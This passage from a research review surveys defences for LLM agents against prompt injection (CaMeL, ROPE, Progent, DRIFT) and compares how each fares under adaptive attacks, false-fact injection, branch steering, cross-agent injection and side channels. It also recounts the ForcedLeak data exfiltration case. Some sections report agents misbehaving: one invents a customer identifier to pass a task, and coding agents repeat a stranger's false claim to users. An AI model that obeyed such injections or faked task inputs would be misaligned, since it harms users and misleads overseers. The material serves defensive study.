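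A proof that P equals NP would be far more serious, because one-way functions and public-key encryption could not then exist. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the refutation doesn't establish that P equals NP. A fast method of factoring large numbers or a large quantum computer would break the puzzle above, but cryptographers have also built time-lock puzzles from lattice problems, which may resist quantum computers. If all these assumptions failed, the theorems would lose their support, but filters would be no better at catching injections, and the attacks that broke the twelve defences used no cryptography.

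### What would settle the question

The strongest evidence for the developers' view would be a low attack success rate on current models after months of testing by people who don't work for the developer. The testers would need to know how the defence works and be free to combine automated search with human attackers. They should use situations the developer hasn't trained on. They should report how the attack success rate rises with the number of attempts, how many harmless texts the defence blocks, and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

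The test would have to be large. If nobody breaks any of $N$ independent situations, the 95% upper limit on the share that are breakable is about $3/N$, so testers would need about 3,000 situations to support a claim that fewer than one in a thousand are breakable. The limit applies only to attackers about as good as the testers, and the developer would have to repeat the test after any major change to the model.

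Evidence against the developers' view would be easier to get. If one inexpensive attack still worked on several current models after their developers had months to train against it, that would be enough to show that an agent with access to someone's bank account needs a limit enforced outside the model.

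## Do planner-based defences hold against attackers who know them?

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke relied on prompts, training or screening. None fixed the agent's plan in advance, as CaMeL does, or checked its actions against a policy, as Progent does. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the low attack success rates reported for CaMeL, Progent and similar systems come mostly from fixed tests, which had also made screening filters look strong. A rule in ordinary software should be harder to beat, because no wording can create an exception to it. But an attacker who knows the rule can look for harm that it permits, such as putting a false account number in a payment the user asked for.

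### ROPE: checking where each value came from

In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) try to close this gap without fixing the plan in advance. The agent chooses its own steps, but each risky argument, such as the account in a payment, must match a value from an accepted source. That source can be the user's request, a message from a sender the user named and the platform has verified, or the user's own records, such as past payments. A language model decides which sources to accept for each argument, without reading anything an outsider wrote. Ordinary software then checks that the values match.

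Let $C_t$ be the set of accepted texts that the agent has read by step $t$. For an argument guarded in this way, ROPE allows a value $v$ only if

$$\exists\, c \in C_t:\ v \text{ occurs whole in } c$$

"Whole" means that a short account number doesn't match part of a longer one. The attacker's text never enters $C_t$, so he can't change ROPE's decision about an account number by rewording his email. Ma and colleagues prove this, and they also prove that a value found only in text an outsider could have written never reaches a guarded argument. The proofs assume that the platform labels senders and records correctly and that the developer has listed every risky argument.

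ROPE would reject the attacker's account number on the tampered electricity bill, but it would also reject a genuine number that appears only on the bill. In one test with no attacker, a user asked the agent to download her electricity bill and follow the payment instructions in it, and ROPE refused the payment. ROPE blocked a call in 96 of the ordinary tasks that failed, and in 83 of those 96 the correct value appeared only in text an outsider could have written.

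AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against ROPE in 51 cases across two benchmarks. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, and in 21 it was in the text of a message to someone the user had chosen. In the other seven, the user had let outside text alone determine a risky value.

ROPE's results also depend on which model chooses the sources. With Claude Opus 4.8 in that role, 0.3% of attacks succeeded on AgentDyn, the benchmark of open-ended tasks, and the agent solved 36.7% of tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash, 5.8% of attacks succeeded. Letting the model only tighten the default rules reduced that rate to zero, but an agent with a cheaper model choosing the sources then solved at most 18.3% of tasks.

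### AutoDojo's rewritten injections

*AutoDojo*, first published in June 2026, adapts injections to each defence. It starts from known attacks and has a language model write new versions, guided only by how many user tasks each version hijacked. After six rounds it keeps the most successful new version. The attacker can't see the agent's reasoning and doesn't know which defence is running. A single injection also has to work on agents serving different users, because someone who plants text in a hotel review can't know what the next reader's agent will be doing.

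The main test covered ten defences and five models, with 389 attack cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel applications. The table shows results for two of the models. "Solved" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent solved when not under attack. "Standard" refers to AgentDojo's fixed attack, and "adapted" refers to AutoDojo's attack.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: solved | Standard | Adapted | GPT-5.4-mini: solved | Standard | Adapted |
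|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 71.9% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

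Adapting the injections weakened the filters far more than it weakened the systems that limit actions. In one case the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. PIGuard removed nearly all of the standard injection, but the adapted one read like an ordinary bill with a new account number. PIGuard passed it on unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

*AutoDojo* concludes that CaMeL and ROPE held up best because they restrict where a tool's arguments may come from, which doesn't depend on recognising the attack. The GPT-4o-mini results support this, but the two systems' lead isn't consistent across models. With GPT-5.4-mini, all four systems that limit actions were within a percentage point of one another. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, adapted attacks succeeded in 0.3% of cases against CaMeL, 3.6% against Progent and about 3.9% against ROPE. Four of AutoDojo's developers also built ROPE,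 so it would be good for another group to repeat the comparison.

Every successful attack on CaMeL was in the travel application. One of the attacker's goals there is to make the agent recommend a particular hotel in its reply. This requires no forbidden tool call, so it probably accounts for most of the successful attacks.

CaMeL's attack success rates are also low partly because it often fails to finish tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, it solved only 26.3% of ordinary tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) found a similar pattern with MiniMax-M2.7. In 5,581 attack cases, CaMeL was secure but the run was unusable, and 4,706 of these runs contained at most two tool calls.

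AutoDojo's attacker is also fairly weak. It never studies a defence's policies, and it developed its attacks on Progent and DRIFT against versions of those defences that used a cheaper helper model, so a better-informed attacker would probably do more damage. A real attacker would also reuse a known attack when it worked better, but AutoDojo's has to write new text, which is why some adapted figures in the table are below the standard ones.

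### An independent attack on Progent

Progent uses a language model to write and revise its policy, and Narisetty and colleagues targeted that weakness. Their injection presented the harmful action as a routine step that already had approval, which they hoped would lead the model to permit it. The agent and the policy model were both Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the researchers ran the whole test three times.

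| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

On average, the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. The researchers suggest that making the request sound routine to the policy model may also have made the agent less likely to carry it out. If so, the low success rate reflects a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

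The test used one weak model and one attack template, on eight user tasks per application. The office tasks don't inform the comparison, because the agent ignored those injections even without Progent. The researchers are independent of Progent's developers, but they work for LaunchSafe, a company whose own agent security tools take the same approach. Still, Progent's developers reported similar figures, roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, for their own adaptive attacks with GPT-4o.

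In this test, Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and the share of tasks the agent completed under the standard attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

### Longer tasks with less certain steps

AgentDyn's tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and agents have 33 tools to choose from instead of 20. CaMeL solved none of these tasks with GPT-4o or any of the three other models in Li and colleagues' main comparison. With Progent, the agent solved 6.7% of tasks using GPT-4o and 25.0% using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded with either model. Li and colleagues found that Progent has difficulty writing accurate rules for so many tools, and that its mistakes build up until it blocks almost everything useful.

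AutoDojo's developers ran their attack on the same benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, leaving out CaMeL because it would have needed new policies for every application.

| Defence | Tasks solved | Standard attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 15.2% | 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 43.3% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

With Progent, the standard attack succeeded in 31.0% of cases on everyday tasks such as paying bills and handling email, while the agent solved only 5.0% of ordinary tasks. So a policy can block users' tasks and still allow attacks if the model that writes it picks the wrong tools to allow.

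DRIFT uses a language model to judge departures from its plan while the task is running, so an attacker can try to manipulate that model's judgements. When Ma and colleagues used Qwen3-235B as the agent, adapting the injections raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5%.

AgentDyn is better evidence about usefulness than about security. Li and colleagues say their attacks are relatively weak against the latest models, and they allow injections only where a stranger could plausibly put them, such as an advertisement on a web page.

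The type of tool also matters. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL's check to agents that run shell commands, and neither adaptation measurably improved security. This result applies only to those adaptations. However, it is much harder to write a good rule for a shell command than for a payment tool, because a shell command can read, delete or send almost anything.

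### False facts inside a correct plan

Most of the attacks so far are meant to make the agent do something the user didn't ask for. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes attacks that leave the user's task unchanged but falsify the facts the agent relies on to do it.

An agent's data includes some facts that an outsider can't normally set, such as the sender address attached by a mail service. Call these $T$, and call the text an outsider can write $U$. If $I$ stands for the instructions and $M$ for the model's response, an ordinary injection $A$ works when the model treats it as part of the instructions:

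$$M(I,\ T,\ U + A) \approx M(I + A,\ T,\ U)$$

In agent data injection, the model treats the attacker's text as one of the trusted facts:

$$M(I,\ T,\ U + A) \approx M(I,\ T + A,\ U)$$

For example, the model might read part of a stranger's email as a separate message from the power company. Suppose the user has asked her assistant to pay the bill the power company sent. The plan is correct, and the assistant follows it exactly:

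```
Genuine email:   read inbox, find bill, pay City Power, account 1111, $84
Tampered email:  read inbox, find bill, pay City Power, account 9999, $84
```

The tool calls and their order match, so a check against the plan finds nothing wrong.

Choi and colleagues added 108 attacks based on false facts to AgentDojo and tested them on agents running GPT-5.2. These attacks succeeded much more often than AgentDojo's ordinary injections, which succeeded in only 0.2% of cases even without an added defence.

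| Defence | Success of false facts |
|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (filter) | 50.0% |
| IsolateGPT (plans first, then runs each app separately) | 40.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with its normal policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0.0% |

CaMeL's fixed plan doesn't protect the values in it. Its normal policies should have caught more of the false values, but a bug dropped the "untrusted" tag when the quarantined model extracted a value. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. Strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, stopped every attack, but the agent then solved only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence.

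These results suggest that a fixed plan adds little protection against the standard injected commands for a newer model like GPT-5.2, which already ignored nearly all of them. An adaptive attacker would probably have done better, as one did against GPT-5 Mini. False facts remained a serious problem, and a fixed plan protects much less against them than against injected commands.

The attack also worked on three coding agents already in use: Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Choi and colleagues got them to treat a stranger's comment as advice from a project's maintainer. The agents asked the user for approval before running the suggested command, but they repeated the false claim in their explanations, so the user had little reason to refuse.

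ROPE should resist a forged sender better because it takes the sender from the platform's label and never from a model's reading of the text. Choi and colleagues did not test this.

### Choosing the attacker's branch

A plan with branches gives an attacker a choice of paths. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. Before seeing the screen, the planner writes a program with about 40 branches on average, to cover whatever might appear. A separate vision model identifies what is on the screen, and the program follows the branch that fits.

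A plan might include a branch for clicking the button on a cookie notice if one appears. In an attack the researchers call branch steering, they disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site using only steps in the plan.

A policy is hard to write here because the same click could close a notice or buy a television, depending on what is under it. Foerster and colleagues instead tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code, or asking a second model, but they also built attacks that exploited weaknesses in both checks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a more rigid check, in which software compares the agent's web requests with those expected on the current branch.

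### When one protected agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how CaMeL's guarantee can fail between agents. They had three CaMeL agents summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. An injection in the database could not change the plans of the database agent or the coordinator. But the coordinator included the summary in its instructions to the messaging agent, whose planner treated those instructions as the user's own. The messaging agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

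Such failures were rare on a broader benchmark. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases with no protection, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none when the agents passed instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. The researchers had turned off CaMeL's policies, so a rule limiting who may receive applicants' details might have stopped the email.

### Side channels

A side channel reveals information through a program's behaviour instead of its output. Suppose the assistant's program loads a page from an outside website once for each unpaid bill. The site's owner can count the visits to learn how many bills are unpaid, although no request contains that number. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated a similar leak, in which a private value indirectly affects a step that an outsider can observe.

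The developers' second demonstration leaked information through errors. If a program stops only when a private value meets some condition, an outsider who notices that a later step never happened can infer that the value met it. The developers also discuss leaks through timing, which their software partly guards against. Side channels mainly put private information at risk and don't let an attacker add a payment to the plan.

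CaMeL's strict mode closes some of these channels by treating everything that depends on a private or untrusted value as private or untrusted too. This is one reason it blocks so many harmless actions.

### What is blocked, untested or known to get through

| Attack | Status | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a tool call that isn't in CaMeL's program | Blocked by construction | The request and tool descriptions are clean, and a single agent does the work |
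| Putting an outsider's account number into a guarded payment | Blocked by construction in ROPE, and in CaMeL with a suitable policy | The labels are correct, and the rules cover that argument |
| Persuading Progent's model to loosen its policy | Barely tested | How well the model judges, and whether a careful person approves changes |
| A long, optimised attack by someone who has studied the policies | Untested | How much harm the permitted actions allow |
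| Changing a value that the policy accepts from outside text | Gets through | Whether the user or a trusted record can supply the value instead |
| Steering a screen-reading agent onto a harmful branch | Gets through | How reliably the agent recognises what is on the screen |
| Planting a false claim in a summary or message | Gets through | Whether the reader checks it |

"Blocked by construction" describes a design, and the software may not match it, as CaMeL's missing tags showed. Testing a proved defence with attacks is still useful because it can expose such mistakes. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), attackers tried 12 times to get an action authorised across a boundary backed by a proof, and failed each time. The system's other defence, which had no proof, sometimes let an attacker change the agent's task or the format of its answer.

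### What an independent test would need

Narisetty and colleagues propose a common test for systems of this kind. The attacker would know the policy and could optimise his text against it. He could also forge labels wherever he can influence them, try to trick the user into approving an action, and look for side channels. The testers would also report how often the agent asks for approval.

A conclusive test would also need independent testers and several current models, as in a test of filters, because many of the results so far come from old or small models. The developers should submit their policies before they see the tasks. The tasks should include genuine changes, such as a power company that has moved to a new bank. If every new account belongs to an attacker, a defence that refuses all new accounts will look perfect.

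The scoring should separate broken guarantees from permitted harm. If an attacker gets CaMeL to make a payment that isn't in its program while the stated assumptions hold, that single case shows that the software doesn't provide the guarantee its design is meant to give. A false account number in a permitted payment breaks no guarantee unless a policy covers it. For attacks of that kind, the scoring should report how often they succeed on tasks the agent can complete when there is no attack, so that a defence gets no credit for an agent that can't do the task anyway.

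## Does the formal specification say what people meant?

CaMeL, ROPE and Soteria can only enforce what someone has written down, such as a policy or a list of trusted sources. If that person left something out, the software can work correctly and still approve a harmful payment.

### One missing condition

The `pay` action for the electricity bill had three preconditions. Suppose the developer forgets the one that requires the payee to have issued the bill:

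```
(:action pay
  :parameters   (?b - bill ?p - payee ?a - account)
  :precondition (and (unpaid ?b)
                     (verified ?p ?a))
  :effect       (and (paid ?b)
                     (not (unpaid ?b))))
```

This is valid PDDL, and a planner will accept it. Now suppose the tampered bill names a company that the attacker really owns, with that company's real account number. The verification tool asks the bank who holds the account, and the name matches. The planner returns a valid plan:

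```
verify-payee   Northside Billing, account 9999
pay            bill 17, Northside Billing, account 9999
```

The attacker gets the money, and the assistant records the electricity bill as paid.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this mistake. Let $\varphi$ be the conditions the developer wrote and $\psi$ the one she forgot. The payments that get through by mistake are those that satisfy

$$\varphi \wedge \neg\psi$$

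A rule $\varphi$ that omits the condition $\psi$ still allows every payment that the correct rule $\varphi \wedge \psi$ allows, so genuine bills go through. The omission stays hidden until someone tries a payment that should fail, whereas an unnecessary condition soon causes complaints because it blocks a real payment.

### How well language models translate into PDDL

Few users can write PDDL, so many systems have a language model translate for them. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the translation keeps the original meaning. Its benchmark pairs 145,918 descriptions with correct PDDL problems about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The model receives the list of actions and their preconditions, and writes only the initial facts and the goal.

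Two correct answers can look different. With only two blocks, for example, a goal of having A on B implies that B is on the table, whether or not the file mentions the table. The researchers' program therefore adds every fact that the goal implies before it compares two problems. Let $s_0$ and $s_0'$ be their initial states, and $G$ and $G'$ their sets of goal states. The problems are equivalent if some one-to-one renaming $f$ of the objects gives

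$$f(s_0) = s_0' \quad \text{and} \quad f(G) = G'$$

Of the problems that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the correct answer. The best fine-tuned model, Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2%. Some errors were fairly technical. The models often declared object types in domains that have none, and their scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored types.

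Those results are now out of date. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (September 2026), Rosa, Santos and colleagues tested newer models on samples of about 60 problems. Their system checks each answer with a parser, a planner and a critic (a language model that compares the PDDL with the description). The tested model can use their feedback to revise its answer up to twice.

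In the table, "accepted" means an answer passed all the checks. The first number in each cell is for prompts without a worked example, and the second is for prompts with one.

| Tasks | Model | Accepted | Correct in meaning | Same structure as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% / 58.3% | 26.7% / 41.7% | 20.0% / 41.7% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 100% / 98.3% | 93.2% / 98.3% | 81.4% / 91.4% |
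| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 76.7% / 96.7% |
| Time and quantities | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% / 73.3% | Not measured | 0% / 6.7% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 98.3% / 96.7% | Not measured | 6.7% / 13.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.3% / 100% | Not measured | 25.0% / 21.7% |

The two stronger current models get nearly all of Planetarium's puzzles right, including over 93% on their first attempt, before any feedback. The sample was probably about as hard as the full benchmark, because GPT-4.1-mini scored about the same as GPT-4o had in 2024. But Zuo and colleagues published the correct answers along with the benchmark, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

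It is less clear how well the models handle time and quantities, such as the due dates and amounts that matter a great deal to an assistant that pays bills. Rosa and colleagues could check those answers only by comparing their structure with the reference, and 7% to 25% matched. This test can reject correct answers. On Planetarium, without an example, every answer from Opus 4.7 was correct in meaning, but nearly a quarter failed the structural test. Still, the match rate for time and quantities is very low, and the errors Rosa and colleagues describe include missing starting quantities.

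The critic was also unreliable. The researchers examined 24 outputs by hand. The critic had accepted 12 of them, including three that did not match the description, and had rejected eight that did. The main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini as the critic, so a stronger model might do better.

Most of these descriptions came from templates or closely followed the structure of the PDDL. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) instead used goals that video game testers had written informally. Six models each translated more than 92% of them correctly. This is encouraging for a narrow domain, although the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, still got 4% wrong.

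None of these tests would catch the mistake in the `pay` action, because they supply the actions and their preconditions. They also don't include an attacker, and adversarial names made LLMFP's translations fail almost completely on one simple task.

### When repair makes a rule weaker

A planner's error messages can help a model correct its PDDL, but they add little once the model is well trained. Jiang and colleagues measured the effects of fine-tuning and feedback separately on NL-PDDL-Bench, their benchmark of 13 planning domains. Fine-tuning raised the share of Llama 3.1-8B's valid PDDL problems that the planner could solve from 9.7% to 80.1%, and adding feedback raised it only to 80.7%. With GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuning lowered the share from 37.5% to 29.7%, and adding feedback brought it back to 37.6%. The researchers tested translation only on four fairly small open models, so these results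 don't show how much feedback would help a leading model.

Feedback can also push a model in the wrong direction, because a planner reports a problem only when it can't find a plan. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes HALO, a system that repairs the actions as well as the facts and the goal. A small model chooses among 21 repair routines, and the process ends once a validator accepts a plan for the current PDDL.

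One of the routines extends a fact from a narrow type of object to a broader type so that a missing precondition can hold. This may fix a real mistake in a puzzle, but in a payment system it could extend a permission from saved payees to all payees, and HALO would count the resulting plan as a success. Other routines check whether the PDDL includes all the constraints, but the process can end without running them.

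Asking the user can make a much bigger difference. Dantas and colleagues report that NL2Spec, a 2023 tool that translates requirements into temporal logic, was right 44.4% of the time on its own and 86.1% when users could clarify ambiguous requirements. Users may find it harder to clarify a rule they would never think to question, such as that the payee must be the company that issued the bill.

### Trust labels, tool contracts and drafted policies

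CaMeL, FIDES and ROPE all depend on correct labels for where data came from. A label can be wrong because of a bug, like the one that dropped CaMeL's "untrusted" tag, or because the developer made a bad assumption. For example, software that trusts everything in a user's folder will also trust any file in it that a stranger shared with her.

Correctly labelled data can also be unsafe to use. ROPE can accept account numbers from the user's past payments. If she once paid a fraudster by mistake, his account number is in her payment history, and ROPE might let the assistant pay him again.

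Tool contracts can have the same kind of gap as the `pay` action. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives a sample contract for an agent that approves invoices. It caps invoices at $50,000, requires a person's approval above $10,000 and accepts only vendors on an approved list. The contract blocks a $1.2 million invoice but would approve a fake $9,000 invoice in an approved vendor's name. The article recommends checking the amount against the balance in the company's own records, but the sample contract omits this check.

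Language models also draft some of the rules, as in Progent and Soteria. Even when no attacker is trying to influence the drafts, they are hard to check because a new domain has no correct specification to compare them with, as Dantas and colleagues point out.

They suggest producing two drafts and having a program search for a case that one allows and the other forbids. For the electricity bill, the program might find a payment to a verified company that didn't issue the bill. The developer could then decide, without reading any formal logic, that the rule should block that payment. The method would miss a condition that both drafts leave out, and such an omission seems quite likely if the same model wrote them. Dantas and colleagues say nobody has studied a full version of the method.

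### The Agentforce leak

In 2025 researchers at the security firm Noma found a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with customer records. Noma published its report on 25 September, and Nytro (2025) reposted it on a security forum as *ForcedLeak*. The report gives the flaw a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and describes how an outsider could use indirect prompt injection to extract customer data.

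The attack started with a public web form for sales enquiries. An outsider could put instructions in the description field, where they stayed in the company's database until an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry. Salesforce had a list of domains approved to receive data, but one had expired and was for sale, Noma said in a statement quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce. The researchers bought it for about five dollars, according to O'Reilly.

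The rule permitted sending data to that domain. Salesforce presumably meant to approve only domains under trusted control, and the list probably matched that intention until the registration lapsed. After that, the rule no longer limited data to trusted domains, even though nobody had changed it.

The case also shows how easily a trust label could be wrong. A stranger wrote the enquiry, but it was in the company's database by the time the agent read it. A system that trusted internal records would therefore have trusted the enquiry.

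Besides the outdated list, Noma blamed weak checks on context and a model that couldn't tell data from instructions, in a statement to The Hacker News (2025). According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Salesforce learned of the flaw on 28 July and began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents on 8 September. It also took back the expired domain. Someone has to keep the new list up to date too.

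### A systematic review of the evidence

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 for research on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents. They screened 71 records and included 38 studies. They rated the evidence for nine of the field's main claims using GRADE, a scale from medicine. Each rating started at "High" and dropped one level for each of four possible problems: weak study methods, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data.

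Seven of the nine claims ended with the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They include the Planetarium scores and the 100% conformance reported for Agent-C and AgentSpec. Most of the seven rest on a single study, so the rating reflects thin evidence and doesn't mean the claims are false.

The other two claims reached "Moderate". One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark. The other is that language models write grammatically valid temporal logic more than 90% of the time, but a valid formula can still have the wrong meaning.

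Only one person did the review's original screening. Three of the researchers later screened the results of a repeated search. They mostly agreed with one another, but they found 11 relevant studies that the review had left out, ten of which were available before the original search. The review's 38 studies also don't include CaMeL, FIDES or Progent, so its ratings leave out much of the work on prompt injection.

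The review also found that researchers had hardly ever tested the whole process, from written requirement to rules to final check, against an attacker. It compared the safety coverage of seven systems and found an explicit test against attackers for only one, Meta's LlamaFirewall. Narisetty and colleagues tested part of the process by attacking the model that writes Progent's policies, but they used only one small model. The lack of testing is a serious gap because an attacker who corrupts a rule while a model is drafting it doesn't need to defeat the checker, which will enforce the corrupted rule.

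### Writing the rules by hand

Supporters of formal rules can reply that a narrow domain doesn't need automatic translation. Soteria's developers needed only a few hours per benchmark to finish rules that a language model had drafted.

This is a good answer when the agent has a few tools with clearly defined inputs, the company already has a written policy, and the facts that the rules depend on are in records that outsiders can't edit. Paying household bills to saved payees meets these conditions fairly well. The developer can write the `pay` action by hand, with all three preconditions, and have the language model translate only the goal. If the model mistranslates the request, the agent may pay the wrong bill, but the money still goes to the company that issued that bill.

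The answer is less convincing for a general-purpose assistant. O'Reilly gives the example of a coding agent that summarises a file, writes code, runs it and queries company data in one session. The article recommends writing rules first for the actions that could do the most damage. For decisions that can't be reduced to a rule about a tool's inputs, such as whether an email is phishing, it suggests making actions reversible and having a person review the riskier ones.

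Even in a narrow domain, a few hours of work produces only the first version of the specification. The company has to keep checking the lists its rules depend on, including approved domains and saved payees, for as long as it uses the agent.

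## Does blocking unsafe actions leave an agent that finishes the job safely?

Suppose the developer has written the `pay` rule correctly, and the monitor blocks a payment to the account number on the tampered bill. The user keeps her money, but her electricity bill is still unpaid. The assistant may find the company's real account and pay the bill there, or it may keep proposing the same payment until it runs out of turns.

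The evidence on whether agents can still finish tasks safely when unsafe actions are blocked seems to conflict. Soteria and Agent-C raised the share of tasks that agents completed within the rules. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah and colleagues found hardly any safe completions, even though their verifier reportedly caught 94% of forbidden actions. Most of this apparent conflict comes from differences in the verifiers and in how the agents behaved without one.

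### The verifier tax study

Sah and colleagues compared three designs on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from tau-bench:

- In Tool-Calling, the model acts directly and nothing checks it.
- In Triad, the same model plans a step, proposes an action and then verifies the action, with a different prompt for each role.
- Triad-Safety also puts the company's policy rules in the verifier's prompt.

They ran every task three times with each design on each of two small open models, for 2,970 runs in total. When the verifier rejected an action, the model received the reason and could try again, up to three attempts per turn.

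| Model | Design | Airline: success | Airline: safe success | Retail: success | Retail: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Tool-Calling | 22.7% | 0.0% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| | Triad | 25.3% | 0.7% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| | Triad-Safety | 23.3% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Tool-Calling | 28.7% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| | Triad | 26.0% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| | Triad-Safety | 25.3% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

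Dantas and colleagues list "Enforcement reduces SSR" among the field's principal claims and cite this study for it, but the table doesn't support the claim. Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one never lowered it.

Made-up identifiers caused most of the violations. In one retail run, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up a "John Doe" with an invented postcode. According to Sah and colleagues, the benchmark's software accepted this and gave the agent full marks. A verifier might have caught it, but the verifier was prompted to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity. That instruction may have been needed for the agent to identify anyone, but it left the verifier little reason to stop the most common violation. Sah and colleagues propose replacing the verifier's judgement here with software that rejects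 any identifier the agent didn't get from an earlier tool result.

The study doesn't test a formal monitor, because its verifier was the same small model that made the mistakes, reading rules written in English. The system also carried out the last proposal anyway after three rejections in a row, which no formal monitor would do. This had little effect on the results. It happened in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier, and counting those runs as failures removed one success.

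The "tax" in the title refers to computation. Triad and Triad-Safety used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as Tool-Calling. Runs averaged little more than one rejection each, so most of the extra tokens probably went to planning and verifying at every turn. A monitor written in ordinary software would avoid most of this extra token use.

### What the 94% and the recovery rates count

Sah and colleagues call the 94% a share of non-compliant actions in their abstract, but a share of episodes in their introduction and conclusion. In their results section, they define it as the probability that the verifier stops a non-compliant proposal before it runs, and say they measured it per proposal. It is therefore a share of actions, as Dantas and colleagues read it, and it applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks.

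Even on that reading, the 94% figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. With Triad-Safety, GPT-OSS-20B completed about 72 of its 345 retail runs with at least one violation that the verifier had missed. If the verifier missed only 6% of violations, it would have stopped more than 1,100 others in those 345 runs. Yet Sah and colleagues mention only three safety rejections for this model on retail tasks. The 94% figure probably excludes most of the made-up identifiers that their later audit found.

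They also report that agents recovered from a block in 21% of cases on simpler tasks and almost never on retail tasks. These two figures appear to measure different things. The 21% is for what they call policy rejections on airline tasks, and the matching retail figure for GPT-OSS-20B is 17%. The near-zero figure is for the three safety rejections just mentioned.

"Recovery" here means that the run ended in success, whether or not it was safe. Across both models, runs with a rejection but no tool errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. Most runs failed even without a rejection or tool error, and those with only a rejection failed slightly more often.

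Dantas and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that blocking might still cause trouble because models see few examples in training of what to do after a refusal. A block would then put them in an unfamiliar situation, where one mistake leads to another. If a model errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, the expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps could grow like $T^2\epsilon$ instead of $T\epsilon$. Sah and colleagues' data give this hypothesis little support, since fewer than 5% of rejections were followed by another in the same turn.

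### A guard that misses the danger

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an agent operating a desktop computer. Each of the 45 tasks combined an ordinary request with a trap, and none involved an attacker. In one, the user asks the agent to clear her YouTube history, but the browser also holds other history that should stay. The agent had already shown that it could do the tasks without the traps. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, served as the guard, reviewing each proposed action and explaining its objections. The run ended if the guard blocked three proposals in a row.

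Without the guard, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the guard, it again completed 28 safely, but unsafe completions fell to 15 (from 37.8% to 33.3% of tasks). The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had been safe. With so few tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance.

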